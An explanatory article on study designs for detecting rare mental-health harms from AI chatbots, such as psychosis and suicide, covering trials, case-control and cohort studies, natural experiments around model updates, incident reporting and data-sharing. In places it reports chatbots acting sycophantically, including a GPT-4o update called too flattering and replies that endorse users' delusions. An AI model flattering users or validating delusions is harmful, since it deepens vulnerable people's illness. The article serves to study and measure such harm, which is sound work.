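App users who used guided therapy sessions had larger reductions in anxiety. They chose the sessions themselves, as participants in the MIT trial chose heavy use, but here the self-selection favours the chatbot, because people who were already recovering may have had the energy for a guided session.

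Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that access to a generative AI chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

### Why trials can't count rare harms

None of these trials could have detected a rise in psychosis or suicide. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has a psychotic episode during a trial without a chatbot, and that using one doubles the risk to 2 in 10,000. Researchers usually want a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its *power*), while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The number of people needed in each group is

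n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these risks,

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000.

In a trial of that size, the expected number of episodes would be about 24 in one group and 47 in the other. Among Fang's 981 participants, it would be 0.1 or 0.2 in total. If the risk of 1 in 10,000 is over a year, a four-week trial would have only a thirteenth as many episodes and would need about 3 million people in each group.

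Cost is one obstacle to a trial with two groups of 235,000 people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), the companion paper to the MIT trial, reports that participants were paid $100 each. At that rate, the larger trial would cost $47 million. Only a company that randomly varied its own product among millions of users could easily reach that sample size.

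The participants also used the chatbot differently from people in the reported cases. The average person in the MIT trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the month, while Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours in three weeks. Researchers can't ethically push volunteers to use a chatbot that much, and most wouldn't do so on their own.

Researchers therefore measure outcomes that change in many people and may come before serious harm. A trial could randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral chatbot and compare the two groups on measures that Morrin recommends, such as certainty, the urge to continue and sleep. It would need only about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in any one of these measures.

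The smaller trial can't show how often these changes lead to serious harm. In Kirk's trial, attachment to the warmer chatbots grew while emotional health stayed the same, so attachment can grow without a change in emotional health. Greater certainty and later nights are not necessarily harmful either, since people also become more certain of true beliefs and stay up late reading good novels.

Serious harm to a few people may also barely change the average. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by two standard deviations and left the rest unchanged, the average would move by 0.002, far less than the 0.05 margin of error in Kirk's trial. About 11% of the participants in that trial, or some 220 people, also didn't finish. Most had probably lost interest, but a person who became psychotic in the second week would be among those least likely to complete the final questionnaire.

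## Study designs for rare harms, and the data they need

A trial would need hundreds of thousands of volunteers to count psychotic episodes, but epidemiologists regularly study harms that are too rare for trials, such as vaccine side effects. They start from people who have already become ill, follow large populations through their medical records, or study the effects of a sudden change in a product. These methods suit chatbots well because every message has a date and time, but researchers would need to link messages held by companies to outcomes recorded by hospitals and coroners.

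### Working back from patients

In a *case-control study*, researchers recruit people who have an illness (the cases) and similar people who don't (the controls), then compare their past exposure. Suppose a team recruits 200 patients in a first episode of psychosis and 200 people of the same ages from the same towns. The team defines heavy use as more than two hours a day with a chatbot over the previous three months. If 40 of the patients and 20 of the controls were heavy users, the odds ratio is

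(40 ÷ 160) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 2.25.

Because first episodes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so heavy users would seem a little over twice as likely to become psychotic. The study has only 400 people, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.0. If the whole association were causal, about 22 of the 200 patients would not have become ill when they did if they had not been heavy users.

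But the same numbers could arise even if chatbots caused no harm. Psychosis often develops over months, with poor sleep, suspicion and withdrawal from friends, and a person in that state may turn to a chatbot for company or explanations. Suppose 20 of the patients would have been heavy users anyway, the number expected from the rate among controls, and another 20 became heavy users because they were already becoming ill. Then 40 patients are heavy users, and the odds ratio is 2.25.

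Early illness may itself increase chatbot use, so researchers can measure use well before symptoms appear. They might measure a patient's use during the year that ended six months before the first symptoms, and each control's use over the same dates, because chatbot use has grown so quickly. If 20 patients and 20 controls were heavy users then, the odds ratio falls to 1, and early illness probably explains the later gap in use. If 36 patients and 20 controls were heavy users, the ratio is still about 2, and early illness is a less convincing explanation.

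An earlier exposure window would miss harm that happens fast. Ms. A became deluded within about two days of starting to question ChatGPT about her brother, so a study restricted to earlier use would count her as unexposed. Researchers should therefore report results for both the earlier and later windows. An association that appears only in the later window could mean either that chatbots cause harm quickly or that illness leads people to use them.

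Moving the window doesn't remove lifelong differences between people either. Among the young adults in Buck and Maheux's survey who had tried AI, those who scored high for early signs of psychosis had about 2.6 times the odds of using it several times a day. If such people were heavy users years before they became ill, even an early window would show an association. Researchers would need to match patients and controls on family history, drug use and earlier symptoms as well as age.

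Memory is another source of bias. A patient's parents, who have spent weeks wondering what went wrong, will recall late nights with a chatbot that a control's parents have forgotten. Account exports would largely solve this because they record the date of each conversation, although users may have deleted some.

A case-control study is the cheapest of these designs. An early-psychosis service could start one with a questionnaire and a request for account exports, but nobody seems to have published one on chatbots yet.

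### Following users through their medical records

In a *cohort study*, researchers enrol people who are well, record their chatbot use and follow them to see who becomes ill. Because they record use before anyone becomes ill, later memories can't distort the record. They also know how many people they enrolled, so they can calculate the rate of illness.

A cohort study of a rare harm has to be very large. If 1 person in 10,000 has a psychotic episode each year, 50,000 heavy users followed for two years would have about 10 episodes. A cohort large enough to detect a moderate increase therefore has to draw on existing records. Denmark is an obvious place to do this because residents have a personal number that links their hospital visits, prescriptions and cause of death. The Danish registers don't record chatbot use, so a company or the users would have to supply that data.

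People who consent to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. A man who thinks his chatbot has entrusted him with a secret is unlikely to give researchers the transcript. If the sickest users refuse, a linked cohort will underestimate the harm.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan a smaller linked study that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment, as López González describes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, says heavy chatbot use could cause psychosis, worsen it, or merely be a symptom, just as one patient takes many showers when becoming manic.

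When UCSF announced the study, it planned to start work "later this year" and didn't say how many patients the study would include. The logs could show whether delusional ideas appeared before or after heavy chatbot use began, which the case reports rarely establish. But everyone in the study will have a mental illness, so it can't show how often healthy users become ill.

Sarma also hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. A marker identified from patients' logs alone might be just as common among heavy users who are well. The team would also have to test it on those users' conversations before a company relied on it. Otherwise, most of the alerts could be false.

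### Comparing people with themselves

A *self-controlled study* includes only people who became ill and compares different periods of each person's life. Imagine 100 people who each had one psychotic episode during a year, and who each had 10 weeks of heavy chatbot use and 42 weeks of light use. If use made no difference, about 19 of the episodes would begin in heavy weeks. If 40 did, the rate in heavy weeks would be

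(40 ÷ 10) ÷ (60 ÷ 42) = 2.8

times the rate in light weeks.

This comparison controls for anything about a person that stays the same over the year, including genes, childhood and personality, even if the researchers don't know about it. It would address much of the problem that Buck and Maheux's survey raises for case-control studies.

A self-controlled study can't control for things that change from week to week, such as a bereavement or a run of sleepless nights. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise clinicians to check whether a patient's chatbot use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. A self-controlled study would need the same information, with dates. Sleep data from phones or watches could supply some of it.

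Reverse causation also remains possible. Researchers can check for it by looking at the two or three weeks before each spell of heavy use. If first symptoms are unusually common in those weeks, the illness is probably causing the heavy use.

Studies of suicide need a variation on this design, because there are no weeks after the death to compare. In a *case-crossover study*, researchers compare the week before the death with earlier weeks in the same person's life. Chatbot use has been rising across the whole population, so it will tend to be higher in the last week than in earlier ones even if it had nothing to do with the death. To correct for this, researchers can measure how much use rose over the same weeks among similar people who are still alive. Even with this correction, worsening despair could explain a rise in use like Adam Raine's.

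Self-controlled studies need only the dates and lengths of conversations, not their content.

### When the chatbot changes

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for millions of people on a single day. Users don't choose the date, so a change in their health straight afterwards is harder to attribute to their own circumstances. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*. They usually analyse it with an *interrupted time series*, which projects the earlier trend past the date and tests whether the actual figures jump or change direction.

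Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, applied a simplified version to 137,154 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then described how often each topic came up with the equation

frequency on day t = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ),

where τⱼ is the date of a model release and γⱼ is the change in the trend after it. They allowed the trend to bend at any of 12 release dates and kept the bends that appeared in at least half of 100 random resamplings of the posts.

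Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues calculate that a monitoring system could have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update made the model's behaviour a public issue. They write that GPT-4o appears to have driven much of the rise, but that a formal causal claim would need a fuller analysis. Their equation allows trends to change only on release dates, so it would attribute a change with another cause to the nearest release. Forum posts also reflect what users find worth writing about. Posts about programming, for example, fell over the same years, although people surely kept using ChatGPT to program.

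*Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses the same approach on a forum for people with AI partners. The interruption is the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the outcomes are the emotional tone and topics of each day's posts.

A comparison group makes such results much more convincing. In a *difference-in-differences* analysis, researchers subtract the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) shows why this matters, though it isn't about mental health. After the petition site began testing an AI feature, the trend in petition outcomes seemed to improve in countries with the feature, but it also improved in those without it.

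*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies the method to Reddit users who had started using companion chatbots. Their use of words about thinking and perceiving rose by 8.7% relative to one control group, but the effect was not significant in the difference-in-differences analysis. The study addresses the question more directly than the forum trends do because it follows individual users. However, people choose to start using a companion, often at a difficult time, which could itself explain changes in their language.

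All three chatbot studies measure what people write online. Nobody appears to have published a natural experiment that uses hospital admissions or deaths, although several changes could be studied this way.

| Change | Date | Outcome data needed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025; withdrawn within days | Daily psychiatric emergency visits for whole countries | Very short exposure |
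| Safer version of GPT-5 | October 2025 | Weekly emergency visits and suicides, separately for users of ChatGPT and of other chatbots | Most users got it at about the same time |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors | 25 November 2025 | Self-harm visits by exact age | False ages; few teenagers use the app |
| GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT | February 2026 | Health records or surveys of the people still using it | They had chosen to keep it |

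The April 2025 ChatGPT update would be hard to study because it lasted only a few days, although it is the most appealing candidate since OpenAI itself called the model too sycophantic. If half of the Central Denmark Region's 1.4 million residents use ChatGPT, and 1 user in 10,000 has a psychotic episode each year, there would be 70 episodes a year. That is less than one every four days, so even doubling the risk for four days would add less than one case on average. People whose delusions began in April might also not have reached a hospital until June. It would then be hard to isolate the update's effect because, as Morrin and colleagues point out, in April ChatGPT also gained the ability to draw on earlier conversations.

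The October 2025 update to ChatGPT stayed in place, so its effects had time to accumulate. Winter, press coverage and new parental controls could also have changed the number of recorded harms, so researchers would have to compare ChatGPT's users with people who used other chatbots.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s lets researchers compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. Suppose monthly self-harm visits fell from 50 to 45 per 100,000 among 17-year-olds and from 48 to 46 among 18-year-olds. The ban might then have prevented 3 visits per 100,000 a month, which is the younger group's fall of 5 minus the older group's fall of 2.

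The real effect would probably be much smaller. Only 9% of American teenagers use Character.AI, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). If the ban reached all of them and prevented a fifth of their self-harm visits, visits among all teenagers would fall by 1.8%. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people can easily sign up with a false age, so the ban won't have reached all of them.

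The ban may also have done harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts about companion chatbots, quotes a teenager who wrote that the app "helped me manage my mental health" and was now off limits. An analysis of admissions would measure the ban's net effect, but it couldn't separate the harm prevented from the help lost. The same applies to the people who lost GPT-4o, some of whom were deeply attached to it.

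### Releasing updates in random order

A company could turn any update into an experiment by choosing at random who gets it first, a design called a *staggered rollout*. OpenAI already runs A/B tests before full releases, but its published results describe ChatGPT's replies, not the health of users.

If OpenAI held an update back from 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users for two weeks, the group without the update would contain 12 million people. At a rate of 1 psychotic episode per 10,000 people a year, they would have about 46 episodes in that time. That is enough for a comparison with everyone else to detect a halving of the risk, but not a 10% reduction.

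But the company wouldn't know who had an episode. It could count warning signs in the conversations, but the update may change how often those signs appear. If a model asks more people whether they are suicidal, more of them will say yes, and it would look more dangerous than a model that never asks.

A company could avoid this by randomising places instead of people. Half of a country's counties might get the update four weeks before the rest. Health authorities would then compare emergency visits between the two groups, and neither the hospitals nor the company would have to identify anyone. Because many residents don't use the chatbot, the effect would be diluted, and the company could detect it only if it were large or if the company repeated the comparison over many updates.

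Withholding a safety fix would be hard to justify if the company were confident that it worked. But companies often release updates gradually anyway, and choosing the order at random would not add to the delay. An ethics committee should still review the plan, since users can't consent to an experiment they don't know about.

### Reconstructing a suicide

After a suicide, researchers can carry out a *psychological autopsy*. They interview relatives, friends and clinicians with a standard set of questions, collect medical and other records, and reconstruct the person's last months. A panel then judges which illnesses the person had and which events occurred.

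A series of suicides shows only how often the people who died had used chatbots. To learn whether they used them more than other people did, researchers need controls, such as people of the same age who died in accidents. If 60 of 100 young people who died by suicide had talked to a chatbot about personal troubles, but so had 55 of 100 who died in accidents, the first figure would be much less remarkable.

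Relatives may not know about a person's chatbot conversations. Sophie Rottenberg's family found hers five months after her death, so an interview in the first few months would probably have recorded no chatbot use. Investigators should therefore ask for access to devices and accounts for every death, including accidental ones. If they look only where the family already suspects chatbot use, they will find more of it among the suicides simply because they searched harder there.

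A panel that knows how someone died may read ordinary sadness in a transcript as a warning. To guard against this, researchers could give the panel conversations that stop several weeks before the death, mixed with conversations from controls, without revealing which are which. They could then combine the panel's judgements with a case-crossover analysis of the same accounts.

### Reporting suspected harm

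All these studies take years. Drug regulators also need to hear about new dangers quickly, so they collect reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, who only have to suspect that a drug was the cause. A useful report identifies the drug and dose and describes the patient, the event and its outcome. It also gives the dates when the treatment and symptoms began, and lists other illnesses and medicines.

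Analysts then look for combinations of a chatbot and a reported harm that occur more often than expected. In a hypothetical database of 1,000 reports about chatbots, 60 of the 300 reports about one chatbot mention delusions (20%), compared with 70 of the 700 reports about all the others (10%). The ratio of these percentages is 2, which would count as a possible *signal*. Clinicians would check the 60 reports for duplicates, other causes and a plausible sequence of events, then decide whether to begin a proper study.

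The ratio can't show how common the harm is, because the 60 reports might come from 60,000 users or 600 million, and nobody knows what share of cases people report. A famous lawsuit could double the reports in a month. Many unrelated complaints about the same chatbot, say about sexual content, would lower the share that mention delusions and could hide a real signal.

Reporting works worst for mental health harms. The US system for reporting drug side effects tends to miss psychiatric ones because they are subjective, delayed, stigmatised and hard to distinguish from the illness, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*. Many people also keep their chatbot use private. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*, cites a late 2025 survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice,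 and 63.3% of those had told no one.

No comparable system covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration hadn't authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a US Government Accountability Office briefing. General chatbots aren't sold as medical devices, so device makers' reporting duties don't cover them.

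The Human Line Project's website form has partly filled the gap, and Morrin and colleagues describe their analysis of its 185 accounts as "preliminary signal detection". The form for relatives covers the chatbot's name, the type of harm and when it happened. It has no questions about the model version, medicines, recreational drugs or sleep, which a clinician would need to know about to weigh other causes. Only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a month and year for the start of the harm. ChatGPT features in 68% of the accounts, but that may only reflect its popularity.

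Mills Rodrigo reported that the project had collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. This suggests that rules aimed at therapy chatbots would miss most of these cases. The estimate can't be generalized to all users, because people choose whether to submit their stories.

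Other incident databases draw on news coverage, and their entries vary in kind. The OECD monitor logged the Danish study of psychiatric records as an incident, with an AI-generated explanation that the study provides evidence of harm that has already happened. A search of the monitor could therefore count a study that found 38 patients as one incident and a single death as another. If a newspaper had already reported one of the 38, that patient would appear twice. The databases can help people find cases, but nobody should use the number of entries to measure a trend.

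### Clinicians' reports and donated transcripts

Morrin proposes a system that would give better information than a website form or a news search. Clinicians would send in a short report whenever they suspected a chatbot had contributed to a patient's episode. Patients could consent to donate their transcripts, which researchers would link to later admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes of medication and self-harm. Patients who agreed could also join supervised, low-risk experiments that compare more and less sycophantic chatbots, or different ways of ending a worrying conversation.

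The proposal would supply both transcripts, which hospital notes lack, and an account of symptoms, which is missing from chat logs. Morrin expects it to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected cases alone can't provide either. If 50 psychiatrists report 80 cases, the denominator is the number of patients they asked about chatbots, including those whose answers raised no concern. To get an effect size, researchers would also need to know how similar patients fared without heavy chatbot use.

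So clinics would have to ask everyone. Six Canadian researchers offer a set of questions in Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*. Its five headings are:

- *AI use*: which chatbots the patient uses, how often, and what personal information they share.
- *Why*: what the patient gets from a chatbot that other people or services don't provide.
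- *Attachment*: how the patient describes the relationship, and what it is like when the chatbot is unavailable.
- *Reality and risk*: whether conversations have changed the patient's beliefs or treatment decisions, and whether they have covered suicide or self-harm.
- *Effect on functioning*: what has happened to sleep, work, relationships and recovery, for better or worse.

Hudon and colleagues point out that a note reading "uses ChatGPT" has little clinical value. Their sample note records one to two hours of daily use for emotional support and problem solving, no preference for AI over people, no AI-related change in important beliefs or treatment decisions, and better coping with anxiety. If the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers had found notes like this for every patient, they could have compared users with non-users instead of relying on what staff happened to write down.

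AWARE is a teaching aid that nobody has validated. It leaves clinicians to decide how far to question each patient, which is sensible in a short appointment but would bring back the uneven recording that weakened the hospital studies. The sample questions also don't establish whether heavy use began before the first symptoms. For research, a clinic could add a few fixed questions for every new patient, covering the chatbot's name, hours of use in a typical week, and the months when heavy use and symptoms each began. A clinician could ask them in a minute or two.

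### Who can open the data

Users can already export their own conversations, which is enough for a small case-control study. Only the companies can supply model versions, safety flags and usage data for whole populations. Without real conversations, researchers also can't check whether simulated users behave like people, a problem that the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, calls a return to "square one".

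*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, describes three ways to open usage data. Users can donate their logs, companies can publish summary statistics, or companies can give researchers direct access through a technical system. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, favours direct access. In written answers to the US Senate, he argued that independent scientists need structured access to anonymised conversations, with protection for users' privacy (Prinstein, 2025).

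California has made a modest start with summary statistics. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and provides for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, as Mills Rodrigo explains. As passed, the law requires companies to report every year from July 2027, including how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if the software got better at recognising distress, or if the company gained users. The state would learn more if companies also reported how many users they have, how many different people they referred, and how often clinicians judged the referrals correct.

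Virginia considered two stronger bills in 2026 and sent both for further study, according to JCOTS. One would have made companies give users a way to report incidents, publish an anonymised catalogue of them, and issue quarterly figures on matters such as referrals to mental health support. The other would have given companies with at least 500,000 monthly users 15 days to tell the state's attorney general about any known death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to their chatbot.

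The second bill is the closest to drug safety law, but the word "known" is a weakness. A company that never looks for psychiatric emergencies won't know of any, so its product will appear safer than that of a company that looks carefully. A duty to search a random sample of conversations by a standard method would remove the incentive not to look.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia try again to pass a law that includes mandatory transparency. It attributes slow progress on social media partly to "information asymmetry", meaning that companies didn't share the data that researchers and governments needed. It also argues that states shouldn't wait for conclusive evidence before acting on extreme harms. These two recommendations can work together, because a law that takes effect on a fixed date creates a natural experiment if someone collects data on outcomes. By the end of July 2026, 16 states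 had passed chatbot laws, so researchers could compare states before and after each law took effect.

Regulators can also demand information. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking for independent audits of sycophantic and delusional replies. Companies don't have to answer such a letter, but the nine states now suing OpenAI can ask a court to order it to hand over documents. Companies usually give such material in confidence, so researchers may see only what a regulator publishes or a judge unseals.

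Researchers have also begun to organise. In February 2026 the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) announced it was joining a new coalition to document AI's psychological risks. The coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 19 and 20 October, according to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven research areas, beginning with mental illness, crises and deaths, and on plans for shared research infrastructure and a continually updated literature review.

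The coalition could help most by settling common definitions, because hospitals in Denmark and Tennessee can't pool their cases while they count different things. It has no power to obtain companies' data. It describes its literature review as an attempt to "bridge research and advocacy", and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which is suing OpenAI, attended the conference. Companies will cite both facts as evidence of bias if the coalition's findings go against them. Publishing each study's methods before seeing the data would make that criticism harder to sustain.

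### Objections to sharing

Companies withhold usage data partly to protect users and partly to keep competitors from learning from it, according to *Grounding AI Policy*. *AI and Suicide Prevention* adds that legal sensitivity discourages AI companies from sharing information even with one another. OpenAI, for example, faces 33 pending suits in one court, and any internal count of harmed users could become evidence for the plaintiffs.

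The commercial objection to sharing data is weak for most of these designs. A case-control or self-controlled study needs the dates and lengths of conversations, and a natural experiment needs the date of an update. None of this would help a competitor build a better model. The legal objection is more serious, but drug companies face it too. Under US rules, filing a drug safety report is not an admission that the drug caused the event, and a chatbot law could include the same protection.

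Privacy advocates have a stronger case. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) warns that developers may keep chat data indefinitely and use sensitive personal information to build their models. Intimate conversations could also leak from a research archive. Even with names removed, a long conversation about a marriage, a job and an illness can identify its author. It may also describe a sister or a colleague who never agreed to take part.

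Researchers can reduce these risks by collecting less data. If a study needs the content of conversations, software could score them on the company's own computers and release only the scores, such as the number of replies per day that endorsed a delusion. An outside auditor would need to check the software against a sample of conversations, so that the company isn't the only judge of its accuracy. Morrin recommends using as little data as possible, storing names separately from transcripts and medical records, and allowing analysis only in a secure environment with strict access controls. A fixed deletion date would address the worry about indefinite storage.

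Consent is harder to resolve, because a person in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to give it, or may give it and regret it after recovering. Researchers can wait to ask until the patient is well, but this excludes people who never recover. When a patient has died, the family may disagree about what the person would have wanted. Denmark lets researchers use its health registers without asking each patient, which avoids the problem of refusals. The public might accept extending that rule to the dates and lengths of chatbot conversations, but extending it to the conversations themselves would be much harder to defend.
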